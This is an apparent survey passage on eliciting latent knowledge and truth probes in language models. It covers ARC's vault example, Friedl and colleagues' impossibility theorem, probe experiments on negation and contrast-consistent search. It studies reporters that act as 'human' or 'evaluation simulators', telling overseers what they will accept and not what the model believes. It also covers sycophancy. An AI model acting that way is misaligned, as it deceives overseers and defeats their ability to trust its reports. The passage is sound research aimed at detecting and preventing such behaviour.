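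Acting on a probe's score needs its own justification. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) distinguishes what a probe can read from whether an alarm meets a stated requirement for risk and usefulness. In its four test cases, factors such as calibration and the choice of what counts as one event changed the conclusion that the AUROC suggested. The paper recommends abstaining where the data do not support a policy.

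An algorithmic program contains a finite number of tests and runs each only at certain points, so a probe used in one needs only the weaker, relative completeness that Halpern and colleagues define. They note that one can restrict soundness to chosen statements and local data in the same way. For a misuse filter, the only statement is "this prompt asks for help with a cyberattack", and the local data are the states the model can be in after processing a prompt.

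The choice of those sets matters. If the developers have tested the probe only on short prompts, they can claim reliability only for short prompts, and the algorithm should return "?" for long ones. The program then needs an instruction for "?". The rule "If X, block" doesn't include one, because X fails on both "No" and "?". The program therefore lets through every prompt on which the probe abstains. The choice of states also affects the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends running checks only at high-value decision points, such as before a large money transfer, where attacks make up a larger share of cases and an alarm is more likely to be right.

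## Proofs about trained reporters: honest answers and answers an evaluator would accept

Developers can fit and test a misuse filter because people can read a prompt and label it. For other questions nobody can supply the labels, and a model's knowledge would often be most useful on those questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a reporter that states what a model knows even when its trainers cannot check the answer. This problem is widely known as ELK, and they wrote about it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that researches AI alignment theory.

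### The guarded vault

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its core component, a predictor, computes what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best. The footage can look good either because the actions protect the diamond or because they put a picture of it in front of the camera.

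To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. A reporter reads that computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" It is a knowledge algorithm that runs on the predictor's local state, and training determines how it works. The obvious way to train it is on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, in the hope that it generalises to harder ones.

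Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. They assume, for simplicity, that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities.

The direct translator works out the human's variables from the predictor's. The predictor might store what occupies each point in space, while the human thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator searches the points for the diamond and reports the matching option.

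The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage. It computes what a human who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

The human's conclusion is correct on every training scene, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only on scenes where tampering would fool the human, and the training data contains none. If the human did mislabel some training scenes, the human simulator would have lower loss, because it would reproduce the mistakes.

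Better labels help only up to a point. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels the scene. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws and the observer doesn't think of it, a simulator of the observer would mislabel the scene. A simulator of someone who checks all hundred flaws would label it correctly, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

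ARC looks for a training method that works in the worst case, so a counterexample only has to be possible, not likely. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

The 2021 report relies on cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knows a fact, rather than on a formal definition of knowledge. It lists informal signs of such cases. One is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and this tracking improves the model's predictions. This sign is narrower than implicit knowledge, which requires only that the local state determine the fact.

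### Penalties for the wrong reporter

The two reporters answer the training questions equally well, so Christiano and colleagues tried to separate them by how they work. They added a penalty to the training loss, and this penalty determines which reporter has the lower total loss.

The simplest penalty is on the reporter's complexity, but it favors a translator over a human simulator only if the predictor's model is small enough. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but its size doesn't depend on the predictor. A translator only has to map between the predictor's variables and the human's, and this mapping grows with the predictor's model until the simulator is simpler. If the predictor computes with atoms or fields, for example, the mapping may need a very long description just to answer "How many people are in the room?"

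A linear probe takes this penalty to an extreme because it allows only a weighted sum, which cannot infer what a human would conclude from some footage. It can still read off that conclusion if the model has already computed it, and to predict human text, a language model often has to compute what people believe.

Another penalty relies on the order in which the predictor computes things. The human simulator needs the footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can stop as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads, plus its own. Their counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, then steals it only if nobody will notice. Once the predictor has computed the rigging, its variables show that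 the human will believe the diamond is safe, but it has not yet worked out whether the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops there and answers "Yes" gets a smaller penalty than an honest one. For the same reason, a probe on an early layer may read what the human is expected to believe instead of the truth.

A third penalty applies to inconsistent answers. Given two nearly identical scenes, one with visible tampering and one with hidden tampering, a human simulator reports tampering only in the first, and someone comparing the answers might notice. But a reporter could compute whichever answers will look consistent to the people checking. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They call this argument far from conclusive, and leave open that with some check, answering honestly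 could take much less computation. Contrast-consistent search depends on a similar hope, since it uses a consistency requirement instead of labels.

### Honesty and truth in a causal diagram

All of these arguments are informal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate the problem with causal influence diagrams and prove theorems about it. A causal influence diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows that show what influences what. Each variable is a matter of chance, an agent's decision, or a utility, which here is a reward used in training. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before deciding.

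The main example is a weather reporter that receives three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed) and a question, then chooses an answer. Sunshine influences the measurements, but neither the reporter nor the developers observe it. The reporter may be able to infer it, but the developers cannot base the reward on it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to reward.

An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. With P for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if and only if, for every possible value y′,

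P(Y = y, given what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′, given what the agent observes).

A football referee's call can be honest but not truthful, either because the referee lacks information or because the referee has a bad model of the world. In the first case, the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee repeats one of their rare mistakes. In the second, the linesmen are always right, but the referee overrules them, wrongly thinking they have taken bribes.

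Honesty in this sense is weaker than soundness. If the agent gives sunshine a probability of 55%, the honest answer is "sunny", even though the agent does not know it is sunny. An honest agent also never answers "?", because it always reports a best guess.

An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution shift. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", the agent learns of this, and the developers check its answers against another station. A robustly capable agent stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from its other information.

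Friedl and colleagues first prove that, for capable agents with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. An agent has "enough information" when, given its observations, only one value of Y has a probability above zero. This is almost the definition of implicit knowledge, if the observations are treated as the local state, except that it ignores situations with zero probability.

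The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They showed that the agent's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most cδ, where c is a constant and δ is the largest amount of expected reward the agent loses under any shift, compared with the best policy. Given the observations, the correct value of Y has a true probability of 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − cδ. If cδ is below ½, the correct value is the agent's best guess, and an honest "Yes" is also sound.

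The result holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one reward, if the best policy depends on the distribution and the agent's answer affects only the reward. The last condition is restrictive because people act on the answers they get from AI systems.

The theorem gives a reason to reward true answers. For example, if an infallible video check will review a referee's calls, the referee does best by always calling what seems most likely, which is the honest policy. But when the evaluator can make mistakes, honest answers may not earn the most reward.

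### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that gives the answer its evaluator believes. This is the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. An engineer who mislabels one program in ten at random makes no learnable mistakes, because the agent's best guess about each label is still the correct one. If the engineer always passes programs with a certain hidden bug, that mistake is learnable, and the agent earns more reward by passing those programs than by rejecting them.

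The main theorem supposes that the evaluator makes no mistakes at all during training, but does on some distribution outside it. If the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may still produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares two goals:

1. One goal rewards the true answer and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator.
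2. On the training distributions the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. Take an agent that pursues agreement everywhere, including outside training. On the training distributions it also earns the full reward for truth, so it counts as robustly capable there.
4. Because the training method is indifferent, it may output this agent.
5. Where the evaluator errs, the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer, although its own model of the world contains the right one.

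The proof relies heavily on its fourth step. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not establish how often training would go wrong. Their abstract leaves out indifference and so makes a broader claim, that no feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. A training algorithm could have a built-in bias towards honest agents, and the theorem would not apply if developers could show that it did. The penalties of 2021 were attempts to find such a bias.

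The result also covers less than the 2021 problem because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a predictor that has no variable for "diamond". Without the assumption, honesty would presumably be harder to secure, and Friedl and colleagues note that it might even be hard to define.

More important for probes, the formal agent is a map from circumstances to policies, with no weights or activations. The theorem therefore concerns training that depends only on what an agent does. Friedl and colleagues prove nothing about methods that read a model's internal state, but they cite such methods as related work and suggest future research on using interpretability to provide feedback in training. If developers could observe an agent's beliefs, they could reward honesty directly.

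### The same gap in a linear probe

Reading activations does not by itself separate honest answers from answers an evaluator would accept, because someone has to fit the probe, usually on labels. Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers. The first is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and −1 if not. The second is 1 if the evaluator would believe it is there and −1 if not. The evaluator labels only the scenes that are easy to judge.

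| Scene | Label | Activation | Truth direction (1, 0) | Evaluator direction (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, evaluator believes it is | True | (1, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, evaluator believes it is gone | False | (−1, −1) | No | No |
| Diamond gone, evaluator believes it is there | None | (−1, 1) | No | Yes |
| Diamond there, evaluator believes it is gone | None | (1, −1) | Yes | No |

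Both directions produce the same scores on the labeled scenes, so they also have the same accuracy, AUROC (1) and logistic loss (about 0.31 per scene). No measurement on those scenes can show which direction a probe has found.

A difference-of-means probe finds neither. Its weight vector is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2), which gives both unlabeled scenes a score of zero. If the model represents the evaluator's belief more strongly, with 3 and −3 as the second number, the weight vector becomes (2, 6). The scene with the stolen diamond and the fooled evaluator then scores −2 + 18 = 16, a confident "Yes", and the other unlabeled scene scores −16. The AUROC is still 1 on the labeled scenes but is 0 on the unlabeled ones. The probe's answers on the unlabeled scenes depend on the relative size of the two features in the activations, which has nothing to do with whether either feature represents truth.

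Researchers can remedy this by getting labels for the last two rows. They can choose test items where the expected answer is wrong, or plant knowledge in a model so that they know the answer in every row. Both methods show how a probe behaves when somebody knows the truth, but they don't test it in the vault problem, where nobody does.

### Attempts at a way round

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new training methods. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. Prizes went to proposals that got past all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, and ARC then published new counterexamples to them.

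One prize-winning idea was to require continuity, so that small changes in the world produce only small changes in the reporter's answers. Consider a series of thefts in which the robber puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. The world hardly changes from one theft to the next, so the direct translator's answers hardly change either. The human simulator reports every theft until the screen goes up too fast to see, and then abruptly reports none. Trainers could penalise such jumps, but they would have to measure changes in the world by changes in the predictor's internal state. If the predictor represents the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change in the state and a large one in the world, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump as well.

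The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers letting the human see readings from extra sensors that the predictor was never asked to predict. This can fail because a reporter can simulate a human who sees those readings too. The post claims only that such failures are possible, without estimating how likely they are.

Another proposal was to train the reporter on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate to a perfect one. ARC objected that the reporter might learn to simulate an evaluator only slightly better than those in training, or might behave badly when asked about an evaluator that the training data could never contain.

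Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested a version of this idea on language models. They put a description of the evaluator into each training prompt and, after training, described an ideal evaluator instead. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong sum earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility as stated in the prompt. When the evaluator was described as 0% suggestible, a level absent from training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, the model kept its original tendency to agree.

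This is encouraging evidence that a model can extrapolate along a scale of evaluators. But in half of the training range, the reward for accepting a wrong sum was below 1, so the truthful answer was already the best one. The training data therefore separated truth from agreement, which they cannot do in the vault problem. The experimenters also always know the answers to single-digit addition problems.

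*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses the problem by changing the language of the training data. Its proposed predictor has one syntax for facts and another for acts of communication, so "the diamond is in the vault" and "someone says that the diamond is in the vault" are different queries. A question in the factual syntax should return what the predictor believes, and only the communication syntax would return what a human would say. The paper limits this claim to knowledge the predictor can put into words, and relies on training to penalise explanations whose stated probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

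Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to predictors that are not agents. Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on whether training favours the intended reading of the factual syntax over the reading "what a careful human would record as fact". The two readings agree wherever the recorded facts are correct. The penalty for inconsistent probabilities might separate them, but it resembles the 2021 consistency penalty and is open to the same objection.

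The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved to a method that reads the predictor's internals and needs no reporter. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with a set of scenes without tampering and looks for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's computation, of why the diamond keeps appearing on camera. In a detailed physical model, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. The method then checks whether the diamond appears in a new scene for the same reason. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the footage is the same but the explanation no longer holds. The method can therefore flag a hidden theft without anyone having labeled one.

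The method lacks a precise definition of "explanation" and an efficient way to find explanations in a large network. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano still describes finding them as the main bottleneck, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. ARC has been more hopeful about toy versions of the vault. It expected that just training a classifier to detect tampering should work there, because there is little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn. Both ARC and its optimistic critics would therefore predict successful experiments on small problems, and such results do little to settle the worst case.

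*two challenges for elk* points out that a reporter has to distinguish what a model believes from everything else it represents. A language model that continues a detective story may represent that the butler is guilty, that the inspector suspects the gardener, and that the story is fiction. A reporter could accurately translate any of these internal states, but only some of them are claims about the actual world.

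## Experiments with labelled true and false statements

The most common experiment on truth in language models uses simple factual statements, avoiding fiction and cases where an evaluator is fooled, which would complicate the labels. Researchers label thousands of short sentences as true or false, fit a probe on some of them, and count how often it agrees with the labels on the rest. How to interpret that count depends largely on how the test sentences differ from the ones used for fitting.

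### From held-out topics to truth directions

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, ran an influential early experiment with 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they used a table of properties. They wrote a true sentence from one row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made it false by substituting a value from another row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

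Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. They fitted it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning facts about, say, cities. At the best of the five language-model layers they tried, its average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7B, where guessing gives 50%. Asking OPT directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave 54%.

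Accuracy with Llama 2 ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the model's training data contained more about cities. If so, some of the errors on elements come from gaps in what the model learned and not from the probe.

They also tested the probe on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. About half of the sentences were true, but the probe classified roughly 70% of them all as true. At OPT's 28th layer its AUROC was 0.76, but its accuracy was only 64%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value chosen using some of the new sentences, increased accuracy to 71%. The low accuracy was therefore partly due to the original threshold, which suited the sentences used for fitting better than the new ones.

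Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used linear probes and simpler sentences. They studied the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, using statements about facts that these models had very likely learned, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (which is false). They also included Spanish–English translations, negations of the city and translation sentences, and pairs of city sentences joined by "and" or "or". Their probes read the activation at the end of the sentence, usually the full stop.

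Marks and Tegmark fitted the probes with logistic regression, with a difference of means, and with contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. A small example shows why the first two can disagree. Suppose truth is t = ±1, some unrelated feature is f = ±1, and the model stores them as the activation (t + f, f). The truth feature lies along (1, 0), and the difference of means finds that direction because f averages out. But the score along (1, 0) is t + f, which is zero for half of the sentences. Logistic regression finds (1, −1), which cancels f and classifies every sentence correctly but isn't the direction along which the model stores truth. In the larger models, the two methods classified about equally well, but adding the difference-of-means direction to the activations usually changed the models' outputs more than adding the logistic regression direction did.

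Their best evidence comes from testing probes on a different kind of sentence. Probes fitted only on "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the 13B and 70B models. The two sets of sentences have almost no words in common, so the probes are unlikely to have done this by recognising phrases.

A probe might still respond to how probable a sentence is, since true sentences are often more probable than false ones. For the city sentences, the correlation between truth and the log probability that the 70B model assigned was 0.85. For their negations it was −0.63, because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark therefore fitted further probes on 10,000 texts that state no facts, half ending in the most likely next token and half in the 100th most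 likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability are correlated. They did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability diverge, so the truth probes were evidently responding to more than probability.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a 33-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on negations. For example, they changed "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Classifiers trained on affirmative statements about other topics were 81–83% accurate on statements about scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on the negated versions.

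Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the classifier's training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%, even though the classifier had now been trained on the affirmative version of every test sentence.

A probe that had found nothing informative would score about 50%. An accuracy of 37% suggests that the probe detects a feature whose relation to truth reverses when "not" appears. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the fitting data. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this feature could be what they call close association. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

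Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that the models represent truth in two dimensions. One direction separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they are negated, while the separation along the other reverses with negation. Affirmative statements alone don't distinguish the two directions, so a probe fitted only on them mixes the two. The paper reports this structure in models from several families, including Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B.

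### A worked inversion

Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the model's activation is (t, 2tp). The first number is the truth value, and the second is twice the truth value, with its sign reversed for negated statements.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
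| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A researcher who fits a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements subtracts (−1, −2) from (1, 2) and gets (2, 4), which is the direction (1, 2). The score is

t + 2 × 2tp = t(1 + 4p),

or 5t for affirmatives and −3t for negations. With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negation incorrectly. Its AUROC is 1 on affirmatives and 0 on negations. On an even mixture of the two its accuracy is 50%, although its AUROC is 0.75, which could pass for a weak but useful signal.

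If the researcher fits the probe on equal numbers of affirmatives and negations, the second number averages to zero within each class. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the direction is (1, 0), the score is always t, and the probe is always right. Only the sentences used for fitting have changed, not the activations.

The probe's result on negations depends on the 2 in the activation. If the activation is (t, ctp), the affirmative probe has direction (1, c) and scores t(1 − c²) on negations. For c below 1, the probe still classifies negations correctly, but by a smaller margin. At c = 1 it cannot tell true negations from false ones, and above 1 it labels true negations false and false ones true. Whether the probe works on negations therefore depends on how strongly the model represents the feature that changes sign, and the researcher can't learn this from affirmative sentences.

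The model may also explain why including only a few negations can fail. If a share q of the fitting sentences is negated, with truth balanced in both groups, the difference of means points along (1, 2(1 − 2q)). True negations then get a positive score only if q is greater than 3/8. In Levinstein and Herrmann's expanded data, the 550 negations made up only about 3% of the sentences, but their classifiers were neural networks, and this threshold applies only to difference-of-means probes. In this example, logistic regression could find (1, 0) from far fewer negations, because that direction separates the classes with the widest margin.

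Bürger and colleagues' method, Training of Truth and Polarity Direction, fits the two directions explicitly. It distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. In a more realistic test, on 52 scenarios in which a model lies, its accuracy was 93.8%, according to the conference slides for *Truth is Universal*.

This answers the objection about negation, but it also confirms that the earlier probes had not isolated truth. The repair worked because researchers knew which feature had interfered and could add sentences that separated it from truth. Other features may need the same treatment. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-authored, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag falsehoods reliably, particularly when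 the correct and incorrect answers being compared came from the same character. The study recommends fitting probes on data in which truth is not correlated with other concepts.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use data of this kind to detect sycophancy, a related problem. Their sycophantic replies agree with a user's false claim. A probe could detect these just by recognising agreement, so 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agree with a user who is right. A probe that has learned only agreement misclassifies those replies.

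### How training can produce a truth direction

Language models learn to predict text, much of which is false, so it isn't obvious why training should produce a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis as an explanation. Under this hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects a falsehood can then predict the next statement better, because it should assign a lower probability to the correct answer.

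Ravfogel and colleagues support the hypothesis with 2,913 annotated news articles. About 2% of the event mentions are labelled "certainly false", and two mentions from the same article both have this label about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect because the labels concern whether the article presents an event as having happened, and a truthful article can report that something did not happen.

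They then study artificial texts of four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Given many possible attributes, a model that works out which case it is in lowers its average loss on the last token by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit when ρ = ½ and 0.08 bits when 99% of the texts are true, so the incentive is weak but still present in mostly truthful text.

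Their theorems concern a transformer with a single layer that has learned a particular pattern of weights. When the model processes y, it adds up one contribution from x and one from y. The contribution from x adds the memorised attribute of x and subtracts x itself. The contribution from y adds the subject that y belongs to and subtracts y. With every coefficient set to 1, the sums are:

- "France Paris": (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0
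- "France Rome": (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), which leaves four separate components.

Each word here stands for a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. (The model uses separate vectors for a word as input and as a prediction, but the cancellation works the same way.) The sum therefore has squared length 0 for the true statement and 4 for the false one. The activation also always contains two other components, one for the current token and one for its position, so the total squared lengths are 2 and 6.

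The model then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to length 1. This reduces the size of the position component from 1 to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 after a true statement and to 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 after a false one. A linear probe can read this component and place its threshold halfway between the two values.

One of the theorems proves that this works in general, and that no linear probe can separate true from false statements at y if the normalisation is removed. The second part has a short proof. Without normalisation, any linear score is a sum a(x) + b(y), up to a constant. Take two subjects with their correct attributes, such as France and Paris, and Italy and Rome. The scores of the two true statements add up to

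a(France) + b(Paris) + a(Italy) + b(Rome).

The false statements "France Rome" and "Italy Paris" contain the same four terms as the true statements "France Paris" and "Italy Rome", so the two pairs have the same total score. Therefore, no threshold can have both true statements scoring above it and both false ones below it.

The other theorem explains how the model benefits. True statements leave a shorter vector, so normalisation enlarges what remains, including the prediction for the next attribute. After a true first statement, the correct attribute of the second subject scores higher than every alternative by a definite margin, whereas after a false one it only ties for the highest score and the model's prediction is less confident. The normalisation step that adjusts this confidence also produces the truth direction.

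In experiments with 512 subjects and 99% true texts, a one-layer model that learned all its weights memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the linear truth encoding appeared only after about 7,500. Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same order in small transformers trained on pairs of natural-language sentences. They also found that Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text, was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a sentence correctly when it followed two false sentences instead of true ones. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that Llama uses the toy model's mechanism, which Ravfogel and colleagues present as one possibility among others.

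In the toy model, an attribute counts as "true" if it is the one most often paired with the subject in training. If most of the texts about a subject repeated the same error, the model would memorise the error and encode it as true. The theory explains how a model could learn to represent agreement with its training text, which matches truth only where the text is mostly right.

### Control tasks and wording floors

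A flexible enough probe can learn labels that have nothing to do with the model. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and compares its accuracy with that of the probe trained on the real task. If both probes do well, success on the real task is little evidence about the activations.

Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar check by shuffling their true and false labels. Their network reached 86.4% accuracy on its training data with the real labels and 62.5% with the shuffled ones. It could memorise some arbitrary labels, but not nearly enough to account for the result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* also includes a probe fitted on shuffled labels as a check on its medical experiments.

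Shuffling the labels cannot show whether a probe has learned the wrong feature. If true sentences in a dataset tend to contain certain words, shuffling breaks the labels' link with those words as well as with truth. A probe trained on the shuffled labels will therefore fail whether the original probe learned truth or vocabulary.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures the contribution of vocabulary directly. The method fits classifiers on the words, word pairs and short letter sequences in each statement, without using a language model. Their accuracy is the floor that a probe must exceed before its score can count as evidence about the model. Garg then expresses the probe's result as a share of the possible improvement:

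(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

The method gives floors near 50% for most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, including 46% for the cities. The floors for the two sets of number comparisons are 99% and 97%. A sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is true for nearly every number that could follow, so a high probe score within these sets shows almost nothing.

Floors for probes tested on a different dataset are more informative. The table compares these floors with the accuracies Marks and Tegmark published for their difference-of-means probes.

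| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger" | "Smaller" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The top two rows support Marks and Tegmark's main claim. The probes trained on number comparisons reach 97% accuracy on Spanish translations, or 94% of the possible improvement over the floor, even though wording learned from the comparisons is useless for judging the translations.

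The bottom two rows show inversions in real models. The 70B probe fitted on statements about cities classifies only 37% of their negations correctly, compared with 75% for the 13B probe. On the number comparisons, the 13B probe inverts instead, with an accuracy of 7%. Neither model size reliably prevents inversion when the fitting data contains only one form of a statement.

Wording accounts for the 13B inversion on numbers, because a text classifier that has learned that large first numbers make "larger than" sentences true gets every "smaller than" sentence wrong. But within the cities dataset, wording alone doesn't predict which statements are true, and the 70B probe fitted on that dataset still gets most negations wrong. A low floor therefore doesn't establish that a probe detects truth, because the model can add other features that aren't visible in the words, such as close association.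 Garg also notes that the floors are estimates and that a better text classifier could raise them.

### What the labels and the probe contribute

High accuracy on new statements shows that a probe can decode truth from the model's activations for statements like those tested. Accuracy alone does not establish that the answers came from the model rather than from the probe or the labels.

A flexible probe can itself compute part of what it is meant to detect in the model. Suppose the activation contains one number for the country a city is in (1 for France, −1 for Italy) and another for the country the sentence names. The sentence is true when the two numbers match, that is, when their product is 1. A neural network can learn to compare them and classify every sentence correctly, even if the model never makes the comparison. A linear probe can't, for the same reason that the toy transformer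 needs normalisation. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a neural network, so their results don't rule out that the probe made the comparison itself.

Labels determine which of the features in the activations the probe reads. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure this dependence. They fit a linear probe to separate true statements from all others, change the labels of statements that are neither true nor false, and measure how far the probe's boundary moves. The further it moves, the more it depends on the researcher's definition of truth. The study covers sixteen models and three subject areas.

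Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements also cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Nearly everyone who knows the city agrees that Sevastopol is not in China. A probe that tracks popular belief therefore gets the same score on such sentences as one that tracks truth, just as the two directions did on the labeled vault scenes.

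## Experiments without labels: contrast-consistent search

A probe fitted on labels may learn what the labelers believe instead of what is true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is meant to avoid this by using no labels. It searches for a direction in the activations along which the two texts of each contrast pair get opposite and confident answers. Burns and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2022, expected few features in a language model other than truth to behave this way.

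### The algorithm

1. Build contrast pairs from a set of yes/no questions and record the activation at the last token of each text.
2. Normalise the activations by subtracting the "Yes" average from the "Yes" texts and the "No" average from the "No" texts.
3. Starting from a random weight vector w, adjust w and b to lower the loss described below, averaged over all pairs.
4. Repeat from ten random starts and keep the probe with the lowest loss.

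Write p(x⁺) for the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" text and p(x⁻) for the probability it gives to the "No" text. The loss for a pair is the sum of two terms:

- consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
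| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A useless probe can minimize either term alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent, and one that always outputs 0 has no confidence loss. The sum is low only if the probe gives one text a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

### Zero loss and the missing sign

A probe with zero loss gives exactly 1 to one text of every pair and 0 to the other. As a knowledge algorithm, it is therefore complete, even if it can return "?" for middling scores, and it respects negation between the two endings. Neither property makes it reliable, and together they make it unsound as a knowledge detector wherever the model doesn't know the answer. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards these unsound answers.

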